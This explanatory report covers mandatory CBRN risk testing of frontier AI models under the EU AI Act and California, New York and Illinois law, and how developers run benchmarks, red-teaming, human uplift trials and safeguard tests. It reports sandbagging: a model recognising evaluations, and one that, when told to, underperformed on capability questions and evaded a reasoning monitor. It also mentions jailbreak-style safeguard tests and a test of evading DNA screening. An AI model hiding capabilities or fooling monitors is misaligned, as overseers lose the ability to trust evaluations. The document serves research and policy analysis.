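# Mandatory chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk testing of frontier AI models in national law

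## What would count as a legal requirement to test for CBRN risk?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can kill many people in a single attack. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have passed AI laws that cover the danger of a model helping someone make or use such a weapon. The laws apply to frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build them.

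As of early December 2026, few of these laws require testing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including CBRN weapons, but lets them choose the tests. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law adds annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, an overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

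The clearest testing duty is in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The article does not mention CBRN weapons, but a separate code of practice covers them. US federal law imposes no duty to evaluate a model's risks before release. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on 4 December 2026, would create one.

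### What CBRN risk from an AI model means

An AI model can contribute to CBRN risk by supplying knowledge rather than materials, such as which step comes next, why an attempt failed, or what to try instead. Researchers call the gain "uplift", meaning the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it. The comparison also matters in law, because the California definition covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon but excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a chemistry textbook.

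Lawmakers have singled out CBRN risk partly because of its scale and partly because incident reporting, the usual tool of technology regulation, produces information only after the harm, which is of little use when the first incident may be a mass-casualty attack. They also had an expert report, commissioned by California's governor, which found that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks from novices "has grown" (quoted in ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). The California Legislature also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

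CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found CBRN weapons in every US state bill it examined, whereas loss of control over AI appeared in most of them and large-scale manipulation only in the European code. But a law that requires testing for biological risk does not necessarily require testing for the other CBRN risks. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes, would let the government block a model over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, but not over chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

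### What "mandatory testing" runs together

Suppose a biologist at an AI developer concludes that a newly trained model poses a low CBRN risk because it is smaller than last year's model and learned from less biological data. She has assessed the risk without testing the model. If her colleagues then give the model several hundred virology problems and score its answers, they have tested it. Posting a summary of the scores on the company's website is disclosure, and adding a filter that blocks answers about toxins is mitigation. If an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own written procedure, that is an audit. If the company needs an agency's permission before releasing the model, that is a licensing requirement.

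A law can require any one of these without the others. The EU AI Act puts model evaluation in point (a) of Article 55(1) and risk assessment and mitigation in point (b), so a careful risk assessment does not by itself satisfy a provider's duty to evaluate its model.

Audits of a company and tests of its model cause the most confusion, because outsiders may carry out both. CSIS discusses a clause that California legislators added to SB 53 in July 2025, and later removed, under the heading of third-party model evaluations. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, the clause would have required only annual audits, from 2030, of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. CSIS also counts the Illinois law as making third-party evaluation compulsory, while Tam describes its requirement as "compliance audits". An auditor can give a clean report to a company whose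 protocol contains no CBRN test, as long as the company followed that protocol.

ARI objects that SB 53 does not require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to reduce it. The statute's own standards don't require this, since they set no level of risk that a developer must get below. But the objection is less accurate about the law's effect, because a developer's framework must describe how it applies mitigations, and the developer must then do what it has described.

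### Six levels of duty

The table below arranges the possible duties by how much they demand. All six statutory sentences are invented.

| Level | Invented sentence | Words that make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk named | "In this Act, 'severe risk' includes the risk that a model helps a person make or release a CBRN weapon." | "includes": a definition, with no one under a duty |
| 2. Handling disclosed | "A developer shall publish a description of how it manages severe risk." | "publish a description": any approach will do if the developer describes it |
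| 3. Risk assessed | "Before release, a developer shall assess the severe risk that a model poses and record its reasons." | "assess": the developer must reach a judgement, from evidence of its choosing |
| 4. Set test run | "Before release, a developer shall measure, by the procedure in Schedule 1, how far the model improves a novice's performance on the listed tasks." | "by the procedure in Schedule 1": the law picks the test |
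| 5. Outside check | "An evaluator independent of the developer shall carry out the procedure in Schedule 1 and report the results to the Office." | "An evaluator independent of the developer": someone else does the work |
| 6. Release conditional | "No developer shall release a model until the Office certifies that its results fall below the limits in Schedule 2." | "No … until": a bad result stops the release |

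Only a text at level 4 or above prescribes a test in the sense most people have in mind. The levels are not strictly cumulative, because a legislature can require an outside audit (level 5) without choosing a test (level 4). Illinois has done roughly that, according to Tam's description.

Real statutes rarely fit a single level, and SB 53 is hard to place. Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" a list of matters, including how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Those words alone create only a duty to disclose, but the same sentence also requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which creates something closer to a duty to assess. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, accordingly treat the law as requiring large developers to assess and manage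 CBRN risk. That seems the better reading, and it puts SB 53 at level 3. The law does not reach level 4 because it requires a particular CBRN test only if the developer has committed to that test in its framework. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as deliberate. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

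Section 22757.12(a) also lists "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risk among the topics for the framework that a developer writes, but this does not itself require an outside check. The developer must later disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and it may lawfully report that none did unless its framework promised otherwise.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closer to level 4 because it requires the provider to run tests on the model, including adversarial testing. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The tests must address "systemic risks", a category broad enough to include CBRN weapons, but the article does not specifically require CBRN tests or set a procedure for them.

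Level 6 appears so far in American proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have such a power. In Anthropic's draft, according to Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model. The developer could otherwise release it, whereas a licence would make the developer wait until an authority was satisfied. Both make release depend on risk, but a missing or inconclusive test result would stop a release only under the licence.

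### Which texts bind whom

A statute binds the people it names, once it applies. In the United States, a "regulation" is a rule that an agency issues under a statutory power, and it binds within the limits of that power. In the European Union, a regulation is closer to a statute. The EU AI Act is a regulation and is "directly applicable in all Member States" under Article 113. Statutes and EU regulations open with passages that create no duty, called findings in the United States and recitals in the European Union. The California finding that mentions "biological attacks" is one of these passages, and the duty comes from the numbered sections after it.

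An executive order is the US president's instruction to federal agencies. It creates duties for a private company only where the constitution or a statute gives the president power to impose them. The June 2026 order on frontier models does not require CBRN testing. CSIS describes it as setting up a voluntary arrangement under which companies may give the government access before release. On 12 June, CSIS reports, the government used statutory power to issue an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, but this did not require CBRN testing either.

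A bill has no legal force until it is enacted, and its wording may change before a vote. As introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have barred new state duties on risk transparency and audits. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that by late November one of the bill's sponsors had announced that stronger state laws would survive, though the full revised text was not yet public. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

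Technical standards, codes of practice, official guidance and companies' public commitments are nominally voluntary. Technical standards apply to whoever chooses to adopt them, codes of practice apply to their signatories, and guidance explains how an authority interprets the law. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which 20 companies signed, have no statute behind them. But voluntary texts can acquire legal force in several ways, which a researcher will miss by relying on the label "voluntary".

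A statute can give a voluntary code or standard legal weight by rewarding compliance with it. Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, a provider that meets a European harmonised standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard is still bound by the duties and must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Kodama and Chen give Meta as an example of a company that declined to sign the code, and quote Commission guidelines that warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

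California's SB 53 holds a large developer to its own framework. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. So a company that promises not to release a model above some CBRN threshold has, in effect, placed itself at level 6, though it can rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The state's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer that chooses to follow it violates state law if it falls short. This provision does not cover testing.

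Contracts and licences work similarly. If a government buyer writes a testing standard into a contract, the supplier owes that buyer the tests. A licensing authority could make the same standard a licence condition. A federal contract can also override California's SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with such a contract.

### Enacted, in force and applicable

A law is enacted when the legislature and, where necessary, the executive have completed the steps to adopt it. It is in force once it is part of the law, and a provision is applicable once people must comply with it. American sources often use "effective" for both "in force" and "applicable".

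New York's law is the simplest example of a requirement that has been enacted but is not yet binding. The state's online code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), already lists the law's sections, with a note that they take effect on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, no developer has to obey them yet. The 2025 act's text is out of date because the New York State Senate's amending act repealed the article it had added and replaced it with a new one.

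In Europe the stages are further apart. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The chapter that contains Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, a date the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also gives. Article 113 of the Act delayed Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, until 2 August 2026, so the duty to evaluate applied for a year without the power to fine.

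Recitals can be misleading about when duties apply. The first recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all rules will apply, but it describes the act before the amendment. The amended Article 113 moves some duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

Different parts of a statute can also take effect under different conditions. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and its duties for developers took effect in January 2026. Its section on a public computing cluster becomes operative only if the state funds the cluster. Good secondary sources can get such dates wrong. CSIS, for example, gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53, which is a year late.

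## What does a CBRN test of an AI model consist of?

Developers that choose their own CBRN tests use a few methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In a red-team exercise, people probe the model as an attacker might, changing their approach as they go. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. Of the three methods, only controlled studies measure uplift directly, but they are by far the slowest.

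### Benchmarks and long tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has 322 questions on the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory, especially for working out why an experiment failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its flagship model, each question offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%.

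OpenAI also runs a test of 108 short-answer questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Astra scored 41.4%, below the 54% that marks the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates. The model looks far better than experts on the other test, although both concern laboratory troubleshooting.

Neither score shows whether a person using the model could do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks also don't test manual skill.

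Longer tasks come closer to real research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one in which the model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score higher. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that partners with Anthropic, grades the results with the same rubric it has used for 57 human specialists. The comparison is unusually fair because the model and the specialists get similar amounts of time, and the data are unpublished, so the model cannot have seen them in training. But all the work happens on a computer, and Anthropic treats a high score as an early sign, not proof, that a model can design new biological sequences.

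### Red-teaming by specialists

For its red-teaming, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to rate its help. A rating of 0 means the model provided nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means it provided insights that few experts could supply. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures whether the plan would work.

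There is no control group, so each reviewer compares the model with their own sense of what a textbook or a colleague would have offered. Reviewers can differ widely. Two of the chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it a score of 0.

Red-teaming finds faults that a fixed set of questions would miss. Anthropic's reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and figures that were guesses. The model's answers also understated practical obstacles until someone challenged them. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while others kept working from them, so the help an expert gets from a model is a poor guide to the help a novice would get.

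### Trials with human participants

Few developers have published trials that compare people with and without a model. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. (The Frontier Model Forum's own list of published evaluations includes controlled studies by OpenAI and Meta from 2024, so the two counts evidently used different criteria.)

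A plan on paper may fail in the laboratory, so Hong and colleagues tested practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. From June to August 2025, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no protocols and no help from staff. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off.

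The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The primary endpoint, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

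Other results tended to favour the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step.

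The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI access modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect or more than doubling it, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the primary result.

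The primary result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only about a third of that share did. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before it ended. In the assembly task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 matched the best specialists in the US labour market on the RNA task. That task is a different kind of problem, and the result doesn't show that a novice could now finish the laboratory work, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models still make the errors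 seen in 2025.

The result also depended on how participants used the models. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More practised users, or models connected to specialised tools, might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. However, uplift has not necessarily grown as models have become stronger. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help, but says that further laboratory studies might change its view.

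Two funders of the trial, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and blinding and advance registration made the trial harder to influence.

### Tests of safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how reliably a model refuses to give harmful help that it is capable of giving, for example in virology, and whether the filters around it work. In OpenAI's simpler test, attacker models write prompts meant to trick the model into giving such help, including on biology, and the score is the share of attacks it refuses. In a harder version, the attacker adapts to the model's answers over a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI compares the results with those of earlier models.

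OpenAI ran these tests without the filters it uses in its products, so they cover only one layer of protection, and only against attacks that someone thought to try. Tests of safeguards also do not measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

A law that requires CBRN testing needs to specify whether to test a model's underlying capability or its safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version, to vetted users. Both would get the same result on a test of underlying capability, but their results could differ on a test of safeguards.

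### The tests behind one system card

Anthropic used the methods above on Mythos 5.1 before release. The table lists the chemical and biological tests. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and "CB-2" if it can replace the rare expertise that novel weapons require.

| Test | Comparison | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
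|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by biology experts | Scale of 0 to 4 for uplift | Median of 2: saves an expert meaningful time |
| Red-teaming by chemistry experts | Same scale | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert; one gave 0 |
| Red-teaming by Anthropic's STEM fellows | Scale for feasibility | Plans only marginally feasible |
| Exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Specialist teams against generalist teams, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell them apart |
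| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | 0.80 counts as notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| VCT (CB-1) | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' screening (CB-1) | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens | All five criteria for one pathogen |
| RNA prediction and design (CB-2) | 75th percentile of 57 specialists | Above it on both parts |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (CB-2) | A specialised protein model, with no human baseline | Above it |

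Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1 but had not crossed CB-2. The model exceeded the notable level on both CB-2 tests, so the scores alone could not show that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic relied instead on its reviewers, who found that the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only an expert would catch. A law that made release depend on automated scores would have left out the reviewers' findings.

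### Biology gets most of the testing

All the automated tests in the table concern biology, and chemistry appears only in the red-teaming. The contents list of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 similarly has one subsection on chemical risk and several on biological risk. OpenAI says it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both.

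That shortcut could overstate or understate the risk, because growing a virus and making a toxic chemical are different skills. A developer that reports a result for "chemical and biological" risk may have very little direct evidence about chemistry.

Radiological and nuclear risks get even less attention. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading for conclusions on all four CBRN risks. The headings in the July and September cards name only chemical and biological risks, and the September card lists no radiological or nuclear test. OpenAI's conclusions on Astra cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Developers may run tests that they don't publish, but the public record for these models isn't enough to draw a conclusion about their radiological or nuclear capability.

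Nuclear tests are particularly difficult because they can involve classified information. Under section 11(y) of the US Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" includes data on the design of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. A company without cleared staff cannot write an answer key for questions in that area, or judge whether a model's answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US warhead stockpile, on testing its models and on a filter for nuclear conversations, which it announced in August 2025. Outsiders can do little to check tests that rely on classified knowledge. No comparable public programme exists for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so radiological risk appears to be the least tested of the four.

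### Why a test is hard to write into law

A legislature that named a test in a statute would have to expect the test to stop being useful. A benchmark saturates when models score so high that it no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and suspects that two of them have saturated. It is also retiring two of its three older tests for more advanced biological design and introducing three new ones.

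VCT scores show how a numerical limit could go wrong. Anthropic's three recent models score between 0.55 and 0.59, and their order depends on the version of the software that runs the test. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an older version and lower on an updated one. A limit at the experts' average would catch all three models, while any limit set to separate them would do so on the basis of noise.

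Lawmakers would also have to settle details that developers now decide for themselves. On the VCT, OpenAI compares its models with experts at about the 80th percentile, and Anthropic with the average expert. How refusals are scored matters even more. Another OpenAI test has 60 questions about knowledge that people normally pick up only through experience. Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert benchmark of 80%. OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as a success, which raised the score to 90%, above the benchmark.

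A developer can reduce refusals by testing a version of the model without safety training, as Anthropic did for much of its testing. The law would then also need to specify that version and allow for the tested model to differ somewhat from the released one. Anthropic suspected that some weaknesses its reviewers found were worse in the test version, which slightly lowered its confidence in the results.

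The tools connected to the model during a test also matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that testing each alone would not reveal.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it did not say so. A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging, though recognition alone does not invalidate a result.

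OpenAI has tested how easily a model could hide dangerous capabilities. It told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about such capabilities, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would deliberately underperform unprompted, and Anthropic found no instance of this when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. But a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. This is a problem for any law that would permit release because of a low score.

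Human trials avoid some of these problems because they measure what people achieve, but they take too long to run before every release. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, and the paper appeared about six months after it ended. The researchers added two new models during the trial. Anthropic says it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the result would probably not change its assessment. A legislature could similarly require a trial at intervals or after a large jump in capability, with faster tests in between.

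Publishing the details of a test may help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure. Developers would publish the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. They would share detailed methods and full threat scenarios only with trusted groups such as government agencies and other researchers. They would tell only those who need to know about specific weaknesses in a model, at least until they are fixed.

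The proposal comes from the companies whose models are under test, and it would generally keep the detailed methods of uplift studies unpublished. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Forum helped to fund, suggests that this may be overcautious. The researchers used a harmless virus and published their methods at length after an advisory board had considered the risks. The brief itself reports that some experts want greater openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need the details to check the claim.

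*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it report which model version they tested, which safeguards were active, how evaluators drew out the model's best performance and how its performance compared with that of humans. They also state what result would show that the model has, or lacks, the capability of concern. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

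Such a standard could fit into law more easily than a named test, because it would stay useful when the benchmarks changed, but it would not improve the tests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. Its first version applies only to benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on human trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM as a checklist for three developers' reports from spring 2025, all of which predate the standard. A regulator could also check reports against STREAM without choosing any test itself.

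The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the wider process around a test in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, including how developers should identify threats, measure a model's contribution to them and decide on safeguards. The second version, from January 2025, has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The guidance is voluntary, and it describes good practice but does not set a specific CBRN test or passing score.

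## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. All three count expert-level help with a CBRN weapon as a catastrophic risk, but none specifies a test that developers must run. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice, since developers will offer the same models in these states and everywhere else. California's SB 53 came first, and the other two laws copy most of its wording.

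In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later introduced SB 53. The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, describes SB 53 as a pared-down version of SB 1047 without several of its testing and safety requirements. That history makes it harder to argue that SB 53 implicitly requires testing.

### Which CBRN risks SB 53 covers

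Section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

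Either measure of harm is enough, which matters most for radiological weapons, because a device that scatters radioactive material might kill few people and still contaminate more than $1 billion worth of property. The risk of a chemical attack that would injure only 40 people and damage little property falls outside the definition. The law gives no figure for how likely the harm must be.

"Expert-level" describes the help a model gives, so a model meets the description whether it guides an undergraduate or a specialist through work that normally needs a specialist. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, by contrast, depends on whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training. A model could meet one standard but not the other, so a developer that reports only on its own thresholds may not have addressed the risk that the statute defines.

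The exclusion for public information is hard to apply when a model uses public facts to solve a user's specific problem. If a model repeats a page that anyone can find online, the resulting risk doesn't count. But a user might describe a failed experiment, and the model might work out what went wrong using facts that each appear in some textbook. The exclusion covers only information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", and no textbook contains a diagnosis of that user's experiment. The better reading is that this kind of help stays within the definition, because otherwise the exclusion would remove much of what uplift tests are meant to measure.

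Another exclusion applies to harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Harm from an AI agent operating specialised biological software is therefore not excluded if the agent itself contributed materially. The last exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government.

### The framework and the tests in it

Only large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) need a framework. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases the model. The report covers matters such as supported languages and intended uses, and need not mention CBRN risk. The company must also report serious incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that breaks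 these rules faces no civil penalty under that section.

Section 22757.12(a) lists ten topics for the framework. The second is the most important for CBRN testing. It covers the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses these thresholds, which could be a score on a virology benchmark, a result from a controlled study or the judgment of a few biologists. The framework must also describe how the developer applies mitigations after an assessment, and how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally.

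A developer's framework must also describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards. If a standards body published a detailed CBRN test, this duty would not require the developer to adopt it, though ignoring it would be awkward if the rest of the industry used it.

The practical effect depends on what each developer has promised. One developer's framework might commit it to a biology benchmark and a red-team exercise with chemists before each release. If it releases a model after only the benchmark, it has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. A competitor whose framework promises only a written judgement by its safety team can lawfully skip both tests.

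This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a specific commitment, such as a named test with a pass mark, is easier to break and easier for others to check than a vague one. Publication discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and rival companies can see it. Which pressure is stronger is an empirical question, and probably the most important one about whether SB 53 leads to more CBRN testing.

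The statute also leaves unclear whether a developer that changes its framework must follow the old version until it publishes the new one, which it has 30 days to do. The developer could arguably drop a CBRN test, release a model the next day and publish the change almost a month later. The attorney general could reply that the developer must comply with its published framework, which would still include the test.

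### What the developer must report

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

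The report can be brief because SB 53 requires only summaries, not the details of each test specified in the voluntary STREAM standard. The statute encourages developers to match industry best practice in these disclosures but expressly does not require it. Developers may also redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and much of the detail of a CBRN test could fit one of these grounds. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

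A developer can give an outside tester, such as a biosecurity firm, access to an unreleased model without first publishing the report, because the definition of "deploy" excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model.

A separate rule covers models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. They are probably more relevant to loss of control than to CBRN weapons, but an employee with access to an unfiltered model could misuse it in ways that create either risk.

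SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For example, a developer would break the law if it announced that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons when its own red-teamers had found that it does. This would be true even if the developer's framework contained no biological test. The law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

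### Mandatory assessment or mandatory disclosure?

Lawyers and advocates describe SB 53 in two ways. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, groups SB 53 with laws that generally require developers to "assess and disclose" how they manage AI risks. On a narrower reading, SB 53 requires only disclosure, so a developer that assesses nothing complies as long as it discloses that.

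Several parts of the text support the narrower view. The law's title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the legislature declared that it intended "to create more transparency". The word "approaches" fits almost any practice. The rule on internal use covers "any assessment", which suggests there might not be one. And the statute sets no standard for a good assessment, so a court that found a duty to assess would have little basis for deciding whether a developer had met it.

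But the definition of a framework is hard to reconcile with a duty only to disclose. Section 22757.11(g) defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a developer published a document explaining that it had no way of assessing those risks, the document would not contain such protocols. It would therefore not be a framework, and the penalty section covers failure to publish a "compliant document".

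The rules on transparency reports and the list of topics, together with the duty to follow the framework, also support a duty to assess catastrophic risk. For a released model, the report must include summaries of the assessments and of "the results of those assessments", without the word "any" that appears in the rule on internal use. The list of topics implies that assessments take place, because mitigations must be based on their results.

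It is less clear whether that duty extends to each of the four CBRN risks. The definition of catastrophic risk includes all four types of weapon, which suggests that a framework that omits nuclear weapons is incomplete. A developer could answer that it assesses catastrophic risk as a whole and may concentrate on the weapons its models are most likely to help with. This matters in practice because there is so little public evidence about models' radiological and nuclear capabilities. A developer that does not run a test has not necessarily breached the duty, since it could reasonably conclude from other evidence that the risk is low.

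### No fixed duty to reduce the risk

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that SB 53 does not require developers to mitigate risks. A developer's own framework makes mitigation mandatory only if it contains firm commitments. If the framework instead says that the developer will weigh the benefits of release against the risks case by case, the developer could find a serious biological risk, decide that the benefits are greater and release the model without breaking SB 53.

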